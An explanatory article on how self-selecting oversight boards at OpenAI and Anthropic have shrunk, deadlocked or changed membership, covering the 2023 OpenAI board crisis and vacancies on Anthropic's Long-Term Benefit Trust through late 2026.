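# How self-selecting oversight boards of AI developers decay, deadlock or drift from their mandate

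## What is a self-selecting oversight board, and which AI developers have one?

A self-selecting board is a governing body whose sitting members choose its new members, including their own successors. Lawyers also call it a self-perpetuating board. Universities, hospitals and charitable foundations have long used this form. For example, Boston University gained five new trustees in September 2026, elected by the sitting trustees, according to BU Today's *Boston University Trustees Elect Five New Members* (2026).

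Two of the largest AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have put a body of this kind above their commercial business. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the board of a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes the commercial company's directors. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), which has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company and elects a majority of the company's directors. Each body exists to protect a mandate, the purpose its founding documents give it. OpenAI's mandate is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

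In the AI cases, a director sits on a corporation's board, while a trustee administers a trust. Anthropic's trustees elect directors but are not directors themselves. Universities use "trustee" more loosely, for anyone on their governing board.

Most other boards have members chosen by people outside the board. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out. Membership organisations let their members vote. The National Trust, a British heritage charity, asked its members to vote on candidates for its Council in autumn 2026, according to the booklet for National Trust's *Members' AGM 2026* (2026). Some boards have an appointing body, a person or institution outside the board with the right to name some or all of its members. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, combines several of these methods. Its chapters and member organisations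 select some of its trustees, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, selects others, according to CircleID's *Internet Society Seeks Nominations for 2027 Board of Trustees* (2026). In all these organisations, someone outside the board has the right to fill an empty seat, whereas on a purely self-selecting board only the remaining members can fill it.

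### Why founders choose the form

The fullest case for self-selection at an AI company comes from Anthropic, which explained its reasoning when it announced the Trust in 2023. Corporate law gives shareholders the exclusive right to elect, remove and sue directors, and companies often pay directors in shares. These arrangements push directors to put shareholders' returns first. Customers, workers and suppliers can protect themselves to some extent because they negotiate with the company, but the general public does not. Economists call a company's effects on these bystanders, such as pollution, externalities. Anthropic expected AI to produce externalities on an unprecedented scale, from national security risks to economic disruption, and it expected law and social norms to lag behind.

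Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that the law requires to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's commercial company has the same legal form. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the use of this form with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. A public benefit charter is meant to let directors refuse such an offer for the sake of the company's public purpose.

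Public benefit corporation status does not settle who elects the directors, though. Directors may turn down a profitable but dangerous course, but shareholders who dislike the decision may then replace them. Anthropic recognized that the legal form permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to the public. Its founders therefore let people who own no shares elect most directors. These overseers choose their own successors, because the same problem would recur if shareholders elected them. Even an investor who owns a large part of the company has no vote on who the overseers are, so investors cannot simply vote to abandon the mission. This seems a sound answer to investor pressure.

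### What the form costs

The law scholars Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, object that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions of dollars from profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to give up. Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to self-perpetuating independent directors who could override it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several American states followed. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, recounts that Unilever overrode the directors in 2022 and gave the licensee permanent rights, the opposite of what they had wanted. By Fried and Reiter's count, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI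 and Anthropic have ever given such guardians power over investors. These cases give reason to worry, but three are too few to predict much from.

Ben & Jerry's directors were, if anything, too active. The same independence causes a different problem when a board becomes weak, because nobody outside it has the duty or the ordinary power to fill its empty seats. Shareholders of a listed company vote on directors at regular meetings, whether or not the directors want a vote. A self-selecting board has no such elections, so it can put off an appointment without voters complaining.

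Anthropic's Trust shows how weak the outside check on such a board can be. Most trusts have beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees neglect their work. The Trust has none because it is a "purpose trust", set up to serve a purpose. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the Trust, says that the company and groups of stockholders with large enough, long-held stakes can enforce its terms. The trustees have to weigh these parties' interests against everyone else's, so these parties may have more reason to complain when the Trust does too much than when it does too little.

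Much therefore depends on who the members are. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, that picking five people for such a task is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Members of a self-selecting board repeat that gamble each time they fill a vacancy. Fried told Gioino that a governance arrangement has to work for decades, so its designers should imagine successors less congenial than the people now in office.

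### Decay, deadlock and drift

Self-selecting boards can fail in three ways that are easy to confuse, since one often brings on another.

A board decays when it loses members faster than it replaces them and so works below its designed size. A lasting gap between the number of seats in the founding documents and the number filled is a sign of decay. A long fill time, the time between a seat falling vacant and a new member taking it, does not prove decay, because a careful search takes time. Anthropic's board, for example, spent a year finding the first five trustees. Several vacancies at once, or one that outlasts any plausible search, is better evidence.

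A board is deadlocked when it cannot make a decision. Its votes may split evenly or fall short of a required majority, or it may have too few members left for a quorum, the minimum number who must take part for a decision to be valid. Outsiders seldom see a private board's votes, but they can see when a decision is overdue.

Drift is a lasting change in who sits on a board, or in what it does, that moves it away from its mandate. One visible sign is a run of new members whose backgrounds no longer match the expertise that the founding documents call for. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, provides a rough standard by listing the trustees' fields as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Drift is much harder to establish than a vacancy, because new members are not drift in themselves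 and a mandate as broad as "the long-term benefit of humanity" fits many kinds of conduct. Experts who spoke to Ortutay thought that Anthropic's arrangements give the company wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society.

An invented example shows how decay, deadlock and drift connect. Five trustees oversee an AI company. Their rules require three trustees for a quorum and three votes to appoint a new one. Three trustees want a board mostly of safety researchers, while the other two prefer people who have run large businesses. Then one of the trustees who favor researchers takes a government job and has to resign. The remaining four split evenly over a successor, and the seat stays empty for a year. A second supporter of the researchers, tired of the quarrel, then leaves.

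Three trustees remain, which is exactly the quorum, and any appointment now needs all of their votes. The last supporter of the researchers could hold out, but then the body could do nothing if any of the three fell ill, so this trustee accepts a retired bank executive. The trustees who favour business experience now have three votes and fill the fifth seat without help. Every vote was valid, but when the body returns to full strength after two years, its three-to-two majority in favour of researchers has become a four-to-one majority in favour of business experience.

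Drift can also come before decay, as when members resign because they believe the board has abandoned its purpose.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026

The two companies use self-selection differently. This table traces the chain of appointments at each.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the overseers? | The Foundation's sitting directors | The sitting trustees, after notice to a committee of the company's board |
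| Which company directors do the overseers choose? | All of them | Four of seven |
| Who chooses the other company directors? | There are none | Shareholders in a general vote, in which the founders hold 50.1% |
| Who chooses the chief executive? | The company's directors | The company's directors |

OpenAI's arrangement dates from October 2025, when the company reorganised after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all the directors of the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can replace them at any time. At the reorganisation the Foundation owned 26% of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47%, so the holders of about three quarters of the company appoint no directors. They may still be able to remove directors. Not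 For Private Gain, a campaign that has followed the reorganisation closely, notes that the Foundation has the sole right to hire the company's directors but only a non-exclusive right to fire them.

Most directors of the OpenAI Foundation also sit on the board of the company it oversees, and the two new directors it announced in July 2026 joined both boards. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the Foundation's board and is a non-voting observer on the company's. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September, has the same status. Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the safety committee can stop the release of a model. The company's directors oversee its chief executive, Sam Altman, who is also a director of the Foundation that oversees the company. The current membership grew out of the crisis of November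 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and most of the directors responsible soon lost their seats.

Anthropic's overseers sit outside the company's board and have less power to appoint its members. The Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, whose only real use is to elect and remove directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which examines the prospectus for the November 2026 share sale, reports that the Trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. Trustees choose new trustees by majority vote and must give advance notice to the Nominating and Governance Committee of the company's board. Morley and colleagues described a stronger requirement at the outset, when trustees had to consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Under either rule, the company can give its views on the choice but cannot vote.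 Trustees serve one-year terms and may serve again without limit. One-year terms cannot be staggered across different years so that only some trustees come up for renewal at a time.

The seven co-founders control the general shareholder vote that elects the other three directors. Their jointly owned company holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes and no claim on profits. The rules for this share cover both deadlock and decay. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the founders cannot agree how to use the share, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's shares, and that it lapses once the joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders cannot outvote the Trust over its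 four seats, but that they and the employees together can overrule it.

A single vacancy can end a majority of four in seven. One of the directors elected by the Trust resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors from the Trust and three from the shareholders, with the tie-breaking vote held by Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a founder. The Trust itself had one of its five seats vacant when the company filed its prospectus in November, so the four remaining trustees could split evenly.

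### How other developers differ

No other large American developer gives a self-selecting body this kind of power. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose shareholders elect the board. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than half of the votes at Meta, though he owns less than 15% of the shares. xAI is now a division of SpaceX, which gave Musk shares with extra votes before it went public in June 2026.

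Founder control of this sort also protects against investors, and is far more common than a separate oversight body. Of companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 41% had more than one class of stock, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites. Founder control avoids the problem of empty seats on a separate oversight body, but it leaves any public mission dependent on the founder's continued good will. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati founded their own AI companies after leaving OpenAI, and Fried and Reiter observe that neither adopted a guardian structure.

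## How did OpenAI's board shrink, deadlock and get replaced, and who sits on it now?

OpenAI's nonprofit board had nine directors at the start of 2023 and six by mid-July. The six could not agree on replacements. In November four of them dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors had agreed to give up their seats. The board has since grown to about eleven people, nearly all new.

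The table lists the changes since 2018. Most of the dates before 2024 come from *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which Loeber pieced together from archived web pages and the nonprofit's tax filings.

| Date | Joined | Left | Directors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2018 | Reid Hoffman, Adam D'Angelo | Elon Musk | 6 |
| September to November 2018 | Sue Yoon, Tasha McCauley | | 8 |
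| November 2019 to 2020 | Shivon Zilis | Sue Yoon | 8 |
| May 2021 | Will Hurd | | 9 |
| Autumn 2021 | Helen Toner | Holden Karnofsky | 9 |
| January to March 2023 | | Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis | 7 |
| July 2023 | | Will Hurd | 6 |
| 17 November 2023 | | Sam Altman, Greg Brockman | 4 |
| Late November 2023 | Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers | Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley | 3 |
| March 2024 | Sam Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo | | 7 |
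| June to August 2024 | Paul Nakasone, Zico Kolter | | 9 |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi | | 10 |
| Later in 2025 | | Fidji Simo, Lawrence Summers | 8 |
| July 2026 | David Vélez, Robin Vince | | 10 |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano | | 11 |

In the early years, outsiders could not easily tell who was on the board. In March 2019 an OpenAI blog post listed Zilis as a director, while the company's home page and that year's tax filing listed Yoon instead. Karnofsky joined in 2017, when Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he founded, gave OpenAI $30 million. He left in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to found Anthropic, and nobody announced his departure. Loeber infers that he picked Toner, a former Open Philanthropy colleague, to succeed him. A reader objected in a comment under the timeline that Open Philanthropy's claim to a seat had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky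 could have recommended Toner but not installed her.

### Three departures in seven months

At the start of 2023, three of the nine directors worked for OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other six were D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Toner, a director at a Georgetown University centre on technology and security; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn; Zilis, an executive at Musk's companies; and Hurd, a former Republican congressman.

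Hoffman, the first to leave, announced in March that he was stepping down to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, since he had co-founded a rival chatbot maker, Inflection AI. (His LinkedIn profile dates the departure to January.) Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI's board* (2023) gives a different account, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said Altman had asked Hoffman to go and was adamant about it, while Hoffman played down his part in Inflection. Hoffman declined to comment and Altman did not respond. The two accounts are compatible, since a real conflict of interest could also have given Altman a convenient reason to remove Hoffman. If the report is right, Altman pushed out a director who might later have saved his job.

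Zilis resigned on 23 March without giving a public reason. Many people assumed she left because she had children with Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI's other founders, but her testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman — Day 7*, Zilis told Altman and Brockman about the children in July 2022, and the board considered the matter and let her stay. The comment under Loeber's timeline suggests that the situation changed because Musk was criticising OpenAI more openly.

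Hurd left in July to run for president. He had little choice, because American law bars charities such as OpenAI's nonprofit from taking part in election campaigns. He dropped out of the race in October but did not return to the board.

These three reasons for leaving are ordinary and don't suggest a plan to shrink the board, but it was unusual that no one filled the seats. D'Angelo had joined two months after Musk left in February 2018, whereas Hoffman's seat had been empty for at least eight months by the time of the firing.

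### The dispute over replacements

The directors had been fighting for over a year, notably about who should replace departed members, according to a New York Times report from the week of the firing that Willison summarises in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*. Semafor's sources said that Altman had been trying to add people to the board in the months before November.

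The board seemed to be split three to three, and appointing a new director took four votes. Altman and Brockman were on one side, and D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, the three remaining outsiders, were on the other. Most observers thought Sutskever sided with Altman.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argued at the time, in a comment that Willison (2023) reposted, that because the board was split three to three, a candidate's merits mattered less than which side the candidate would join. One new ally would have given either side a four-to-three majority, and with it the power to fill every other vacancy. Each side therefore had good reason to refuse anyone who seemed close to the other. This is an inference from the vote count, not an insider's account, but it would explain how capable directors could leave three seats empty.

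Altman had been in a stronger position earlier. In *OpenAI #12*, Zvi Mowshowitz counts five of the nine original directors as loyal to Altman, even without Sutskever, and calls it an astonishing blunder that he let three of them leave before electing replacements. This count may overstate their loyalty. Zilis testified that she considered Altman a friend, but that several incidents had made her doubt his candour. One was a proposal that OpenAI buy energy from Helion, an unproven fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had disclosed a financial interest.

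A resignation could also have broken the tie, and in October 2023 Altman tried to get Toner to resign. She had co-written a research paper that included some criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. Altman objected that criticism from a director would look bad while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. With Toner gone, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have held three of five votes, enough to appoint whomever they wanted. But they could not remove her with three of six votes, so Altman needed her to resign or a fourth director to vote to remove her.

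This is why the directors took what they say happened next so seriously. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* reports that Altman told some of them that McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go". McCauley disputed having said this. An OpenAI spokesperson said the account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. But Bloomberg's sources said that Altman later offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views, which suggests that something of the kind had happened.

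Altman seems to have relied on Sutskever's vote, and Sutskever admitted in an October 2025 deposition that he had at one point supported removing Toner. But he also testified at the trial that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the firing, as Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports. At the board's request, he compiled a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it only to the three outside directors because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

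### How four votes were enough

OpenAI's bylaws allowed a majority of the directors to remove any other director by written consent, without a meeting or warning. On 16 November, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document dismissing Altman. They told him by video call the next day, then removed Brockman from the board. Brockman resigned as president.

The table below shows an estimate of how much the empty seats mattered. It assumes that dismissing Altman required more than half of the directors in office, that all of them voted, and that any additional director would have backed him.

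| Situation | For dismissal | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six directors, as it happened | 4 | 2 | Altman goes |
| Sutskever votes with Altman | 3 | 3 | Altman stays |
| Toner has already resigned | 3 | 2 | Altman goes |
| One more director backs Altman | 4 | 3 | Altman goes |
| Two more directors back Altman | 4 | 4 | Altman stays |
| Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd all remain and back Altman | 4 | 5 | Altman stays |

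Loeber thought the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. This may be right, because a plan that depends on secrecy is harder to carry out with another of Altman's friends on the board, and Semafor suggested that Hoffman might have had the stature to talk the others out of it. One more vote would not have been enough to block the firing, since four is still a majority of seven.

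A single seat mattered most during the deadlock, while Sutskever still appeared to side with Altman. Once Sutskever changed sides, neither Toner's resignation nor one new ally would have been enough to save Altman. The firing began with the directors' loss of confidence in Altman, but the vacancies made it possible, since the same four people would probably have been outvoted on a full board of nine.

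### Why the majority did not hold

After 17 November the board consisted of the four people who had voted for the dismissal. They had the legal right to appoint a chief executive and to fill every empty seat. They named the technology chief, Mira Murati, as interim chief executive, then replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Sutskever recanted a few days later, but the other three still had a majority. They never lost a vote, but they gave way because almost everyone they were supposed to govern was ready to leave.

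Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board brought Altman back. Microsoft, the largest investor, made the threat credible by offering to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. Through the nonprofit, the directors legally controlled a company worth more than $80 billion, but most of that value lay in employees who could be working for Microsoft within a week. The board also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but they did not reach a deal.

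OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. That reading of the mandate is defensible, since the nonprofit existed to benefit humanity and not to preserve a company. But Sutskever disagreed with it, and it was unlikely to persuade the staff.

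The directors had also lacked information long before the crisis. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). The former directors said the leaders often failed to do so. Toner said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She also testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without approval from the two companies' joint safety board.

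Because the directors distrusted what Altman told them, they relied on a few insiders, which made their decision to remove him harder to defend. Mowshowitz, drawing on reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, says that much of the evidence came from Murati and that the directors kept quiet about their reasons largely to protect her. They did not explain their reasons even to Murati when they asked her to run the company, and she turned against them. They told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid". *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account, also says that the board never persuaded executives and employees that Altman should go.

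Sutskever said in his deposition that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced. One of Bloomberg's sources said that the directors had not expected so many employees to rally to Altman so quickly. The earlier departures may have deprived the board of useful experience as well as votes. Hoffman, for example, had spent years running and financing technology companies and might well have foreseen how staff and investors would react.

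### How the outgoing directors chose their successors

The directors still had something to bargain with, since Altman's supporters could not lawfully replace them without their consent.

The directors secured three concessions: Altman and Brockman would not return to the board for the time being, outside lawyers would investigate what had happened, and D'Angelo would keep his seat. Bloomberg reports that the outgoing directors insisted on D'Angelo partly because they wanted someone there who would remember the events leading up to the firing. They also refused to issue a statement clearing Altman of wrongdoing. In return, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on the board, with Taylor as chair.

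The board formally chose its own new members, but people outside it had a large say in who was acceptable. A text thread that emerged at the 2026 trial shows Altman discussing possible directors with Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, president Brad Smith and technology chief Kevin Scott. Bishop (2026), in *‘Strong, strong no’*, reports that Scott emphatically opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. The dismissed chief executive and his largest investor were thus vetting the people who would oversee him, which is close to what the nonprofit structure was meant to prevent. However, the deal gave neither Altman nor Microsoft a seat.

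The new board had only three members, fewer than the one it replaced, so any two could decide everything. Recruiters interviewed for *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) called it too small to guard against groupthink and said it needed people who understood AI better. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that she had worried about the new members' lack of safety experience. OpenAI described the three as an initial board that would recruit more members.

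### What the outside review found

The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and finished its review in March 2024. It found that the board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Taylor announced that the board had unanimously concluded that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders for OpenAI, though Fortune (2024) noted that the company did not explain what had caused the loss of trust.

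The former directors agree with the review on the central point. Soon after stepping down, Toner wrote that the board had not been motivated by a desire to slow OpenAI's work, according to Robison (2023). In an interview six months later, reported by Fortune (2024), she said that all four had concluded they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". At the trial she again described a pattern of behaviour rather than a single cause, and McCauley spoke of lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff.

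The disagreement is over whether the board had good grounds to distrust Altman, and whether trust can be separated from safety as neatly as the review suggests. Toner testified that Altman did not give the board candid and complete information about the safety risks of OpenAI's products. On this view, distrust was itself a safety concern, even if the directors thought no particular model was dangerous, because they believed they would not hear about one that was. Taylor and Summers rejected the former directors' account in 2024 and cited the review. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Altman told the court in 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not been trying to deceive the board.

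Outsiders cannot settle this from the review, because OpenAI never published a written report. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation in which Altman says he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called that a lie. The former directors are not neutral either, but three of the four have now given broadly consistent accounts under oath, and Zilis, who had no part in the firing, described some similar worries. On balance, the record suggests that the distrust was sincere and had some basis, whether or not the decision to act on it was right.

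### The board from 2024 to December 2026

In March 2024, soon after the feud ended, OpenAI gave Altman back his board seat and added three new members: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. Mowshowitz judged at the time that Altman did not obviously control the board, because the newcomers had no strong known ties to him. A year later Mowshowitz had changed his mind and wrote that Altman effectively controlled OpenAI.

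Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, joined in summer 2024. Okay.ng reported that Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor at BlackRock, joined in January 2025. The board had grown from three members to ten in about fourteen months, whereas the divided board of 2023 had failed to add anyone. The board chose its own members in both periods, which suggests that the split among the directors, and not self-selection alone, had kept the seats empty.

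Two members then left in 2025. Simo gave up her seat in the same year she became an OpenAI executive, and Summers resigned in November after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The next new directors came in July 2026, when Quartz (2026) reported that David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, were joining as OpenAI moved towards a possible sale of shares to the public.

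Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, is a specialist in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and was advising the US government's AI testing centre when he joined the board. The Foundation said he would recuse himself at the centre from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He is only an observer on the company's board, although Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was joining it.

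The OpenAI Foundation had listed no further board appointments by late November 2026. If none of the earlier directors has left, its board has eleven members: Altman, Christiano, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Nakasone, Ogunlesi, Seligman, Taylor, Vélez and Vince. Nine of them, all except Christiano and Kolter, also sit on the company's board. D'Angelo is the only one who has served without a break since before the firing.

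Because the two boards overlap so much, a dispute like the one in 2023 would now divide both. The nine shared directors also make up a large majority of the Foundation's board. That board can replace the company's directors, so most of its members would be voting on their own seats.

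## How has the membership of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust changed since 2023?

Anthropic's Trust has been short of members for most of its existence, though it has had no public rupture like the one at OpenAI. It began with five trustees in September 2023, lost one that December and has not had five since. Nine people have served, and five have left. Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, is the only original trustee who remains.

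| Trustee | Post when appointed | Joined | Left | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Head of the RAND Corporation | September 2023 | December 2023 | Possible conflicts with RAND's policy work |
| Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | September 2023 | April 2024 | Job at the US AI Safety Institute |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action | September 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
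| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | September 2023 | January 2026 | End of term |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | September 2023 | | |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment | January 2026 | August 2026 | Job at Anthropic |
| Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | | |
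| Christopher Stubbs | Physicist at Harvard | October 2026 | | |

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees, whom the company introduced in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees have chosen all new members since. A comment under *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, reproduces the company's explanation of the first two departures. Lichtenberg dates Bernanke's arrival to June 2026, but Anthropic announced it on 9 July.

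Matheny, Christiano and Cuéllar all left within about seven months because another job conflicted with the Trust. Christiano now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

### How long the seats stood empty

The table below counts the trustees in office at the end of each month.

| Period | Trustees | Months |
|---|---|---|
| September to November 2023 | 5 | 3 |
| December 2023 to March 2024 | 4 | 4 |
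| April 2024 to May 2025 | 3 | 14 |
| June to December 2025 | 4 | 7 |
| January to June 2026 | 3 | 6 |
| July 2026 | 4 | 1 |
| August to September 2026 | 3 | 2 |
| October to November 2026 | 4 | 2 |

Over 39 months, the Trust filled 137 of a possible 195 seat-months across its five seats, or 70%. It had all five trustees for three months and only three for 22 months. The count assumes that the fifth seat, empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October, stayed empty through November, and that Bahl and Robinson served until the company announced their departure. If their terms ended earlier, the true share is a little lower.

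| Seat vacated by | Empty from | Next trustee to join | Fill time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny | December 2023 | Fontaine, June 2025 | 18 months |
| Christiano | April 2024 | Cuéllar, January 2026 | 21 months |
| Bahl or Robinson | January 2026 | Bernanke, July 2026 | 6 months |
| The other of the two | January 2026 | Stubbs, October 2026 | 9 months |
| Cuéllar | August 2026 | Nobody announced | Nearly 4 months so far |

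Anthropic has not said which new trustee took which seat, so the table pairs the oldest vacancy with the next arrival. The four filled vacancies average 13.5 months, assuming the seat still open is Cuéllar's, as *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports. Under that assumption, other pairings would change the individual figures but not the average.

The company took a year to find the first five trustees. The Trust then took a year and a half to find one more, and a second seat was empty for most of that time. Three years below full strength is decay, although a careful search could explain a single long vacancy. The two seats that opened in January 2026 filled faster than the earlier ones, which is encouraging, but two cases are too few to show that the problem is over.

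The January vacancies should also have been easier to prepare for, because a one-year term ends on a known date. The Trust announced Cuéllar's appointment on the same day it announced that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms, which left it with one fewer trustee.

Having only three trustees concentrates power, because any two of them could choose the next one by majority vote. Morley and colleagues said that one-year terms would ensure that trustees were frequently re-evaluated by their peers, but for more than half of the Trust's existence, each trustee has had only two peers.

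### A trustee becomes an executive

Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined the Trust while planning to leave Carnegie in July and lead two programmes at Stanford, according to Anthropic (2026). In August he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work and government relations. Anthropic said that he had stepped down from the Trust to join the company and that the trustees would choose a successor under their normal process, but it gave no date.

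He could hardly have kept both roles, because trustees cannot have a financial stake in Anthropic and executives often do. Dario Amodei's pay of nearly $18 million in 2025, for instance, came largely in stock and options, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

The months before Cuéllar left are more awkward, because trustees elect most of the directors who oversee the chief executive. A trustee who hopes to work for the chief executive has a reason not to annoy him, even without owning shares. Cuéllar was one of only three trustees in April 2026, when the Trust appointed the director who gave its appointees a majority on the board. The company did not say in its announcement when it and Cuéllar began discussing a job. There is no evidence that the prospect affected anything he did as a trustee.

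Still, the remaining trustees now know that they could later take a senior post at the company. A ban on owning shares does little to address that potential conflict of interest. Neither Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust nor its lawyers' account mentions a waiting period between serving as a trustee and working for the company.

Besides overseeing Anthropic, trustees advise its leadership on major decisions. When Bernanke was appointed, Anthropic said he would also contribute to its economic research. Such work probably makes trustees better informed, but it also gives them a working relationship with the people they may one day have to oppose.

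### The directors the Trust elects

The Trust has been slow to use its power to elect directors. It was supposed to elect its first director in autumn 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the Trust's choice, the software executive Jay Kreps, until May 2024. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which draws on documents from the State of Delaware, reports that the company's charter then gave the Trust a second seat in July 2024 and a third in November.

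| Date | What changed | Directors the Trust could elect | Its appointees in office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | First election due | 1 | 0 |
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps announced | 1 | 1 |
| July 2024 | Right to a second seat | 2 | 1 |
| November 2024 | Right to a third seat, a majority of five | 3 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joins | 3 | 2 |
| February 2026 | Board grows to seven seats; Chris Liddell joins | 4 | 3 |
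| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 4 | 4 |
| May 2026 | Kreps leaves | 4 | 3 |

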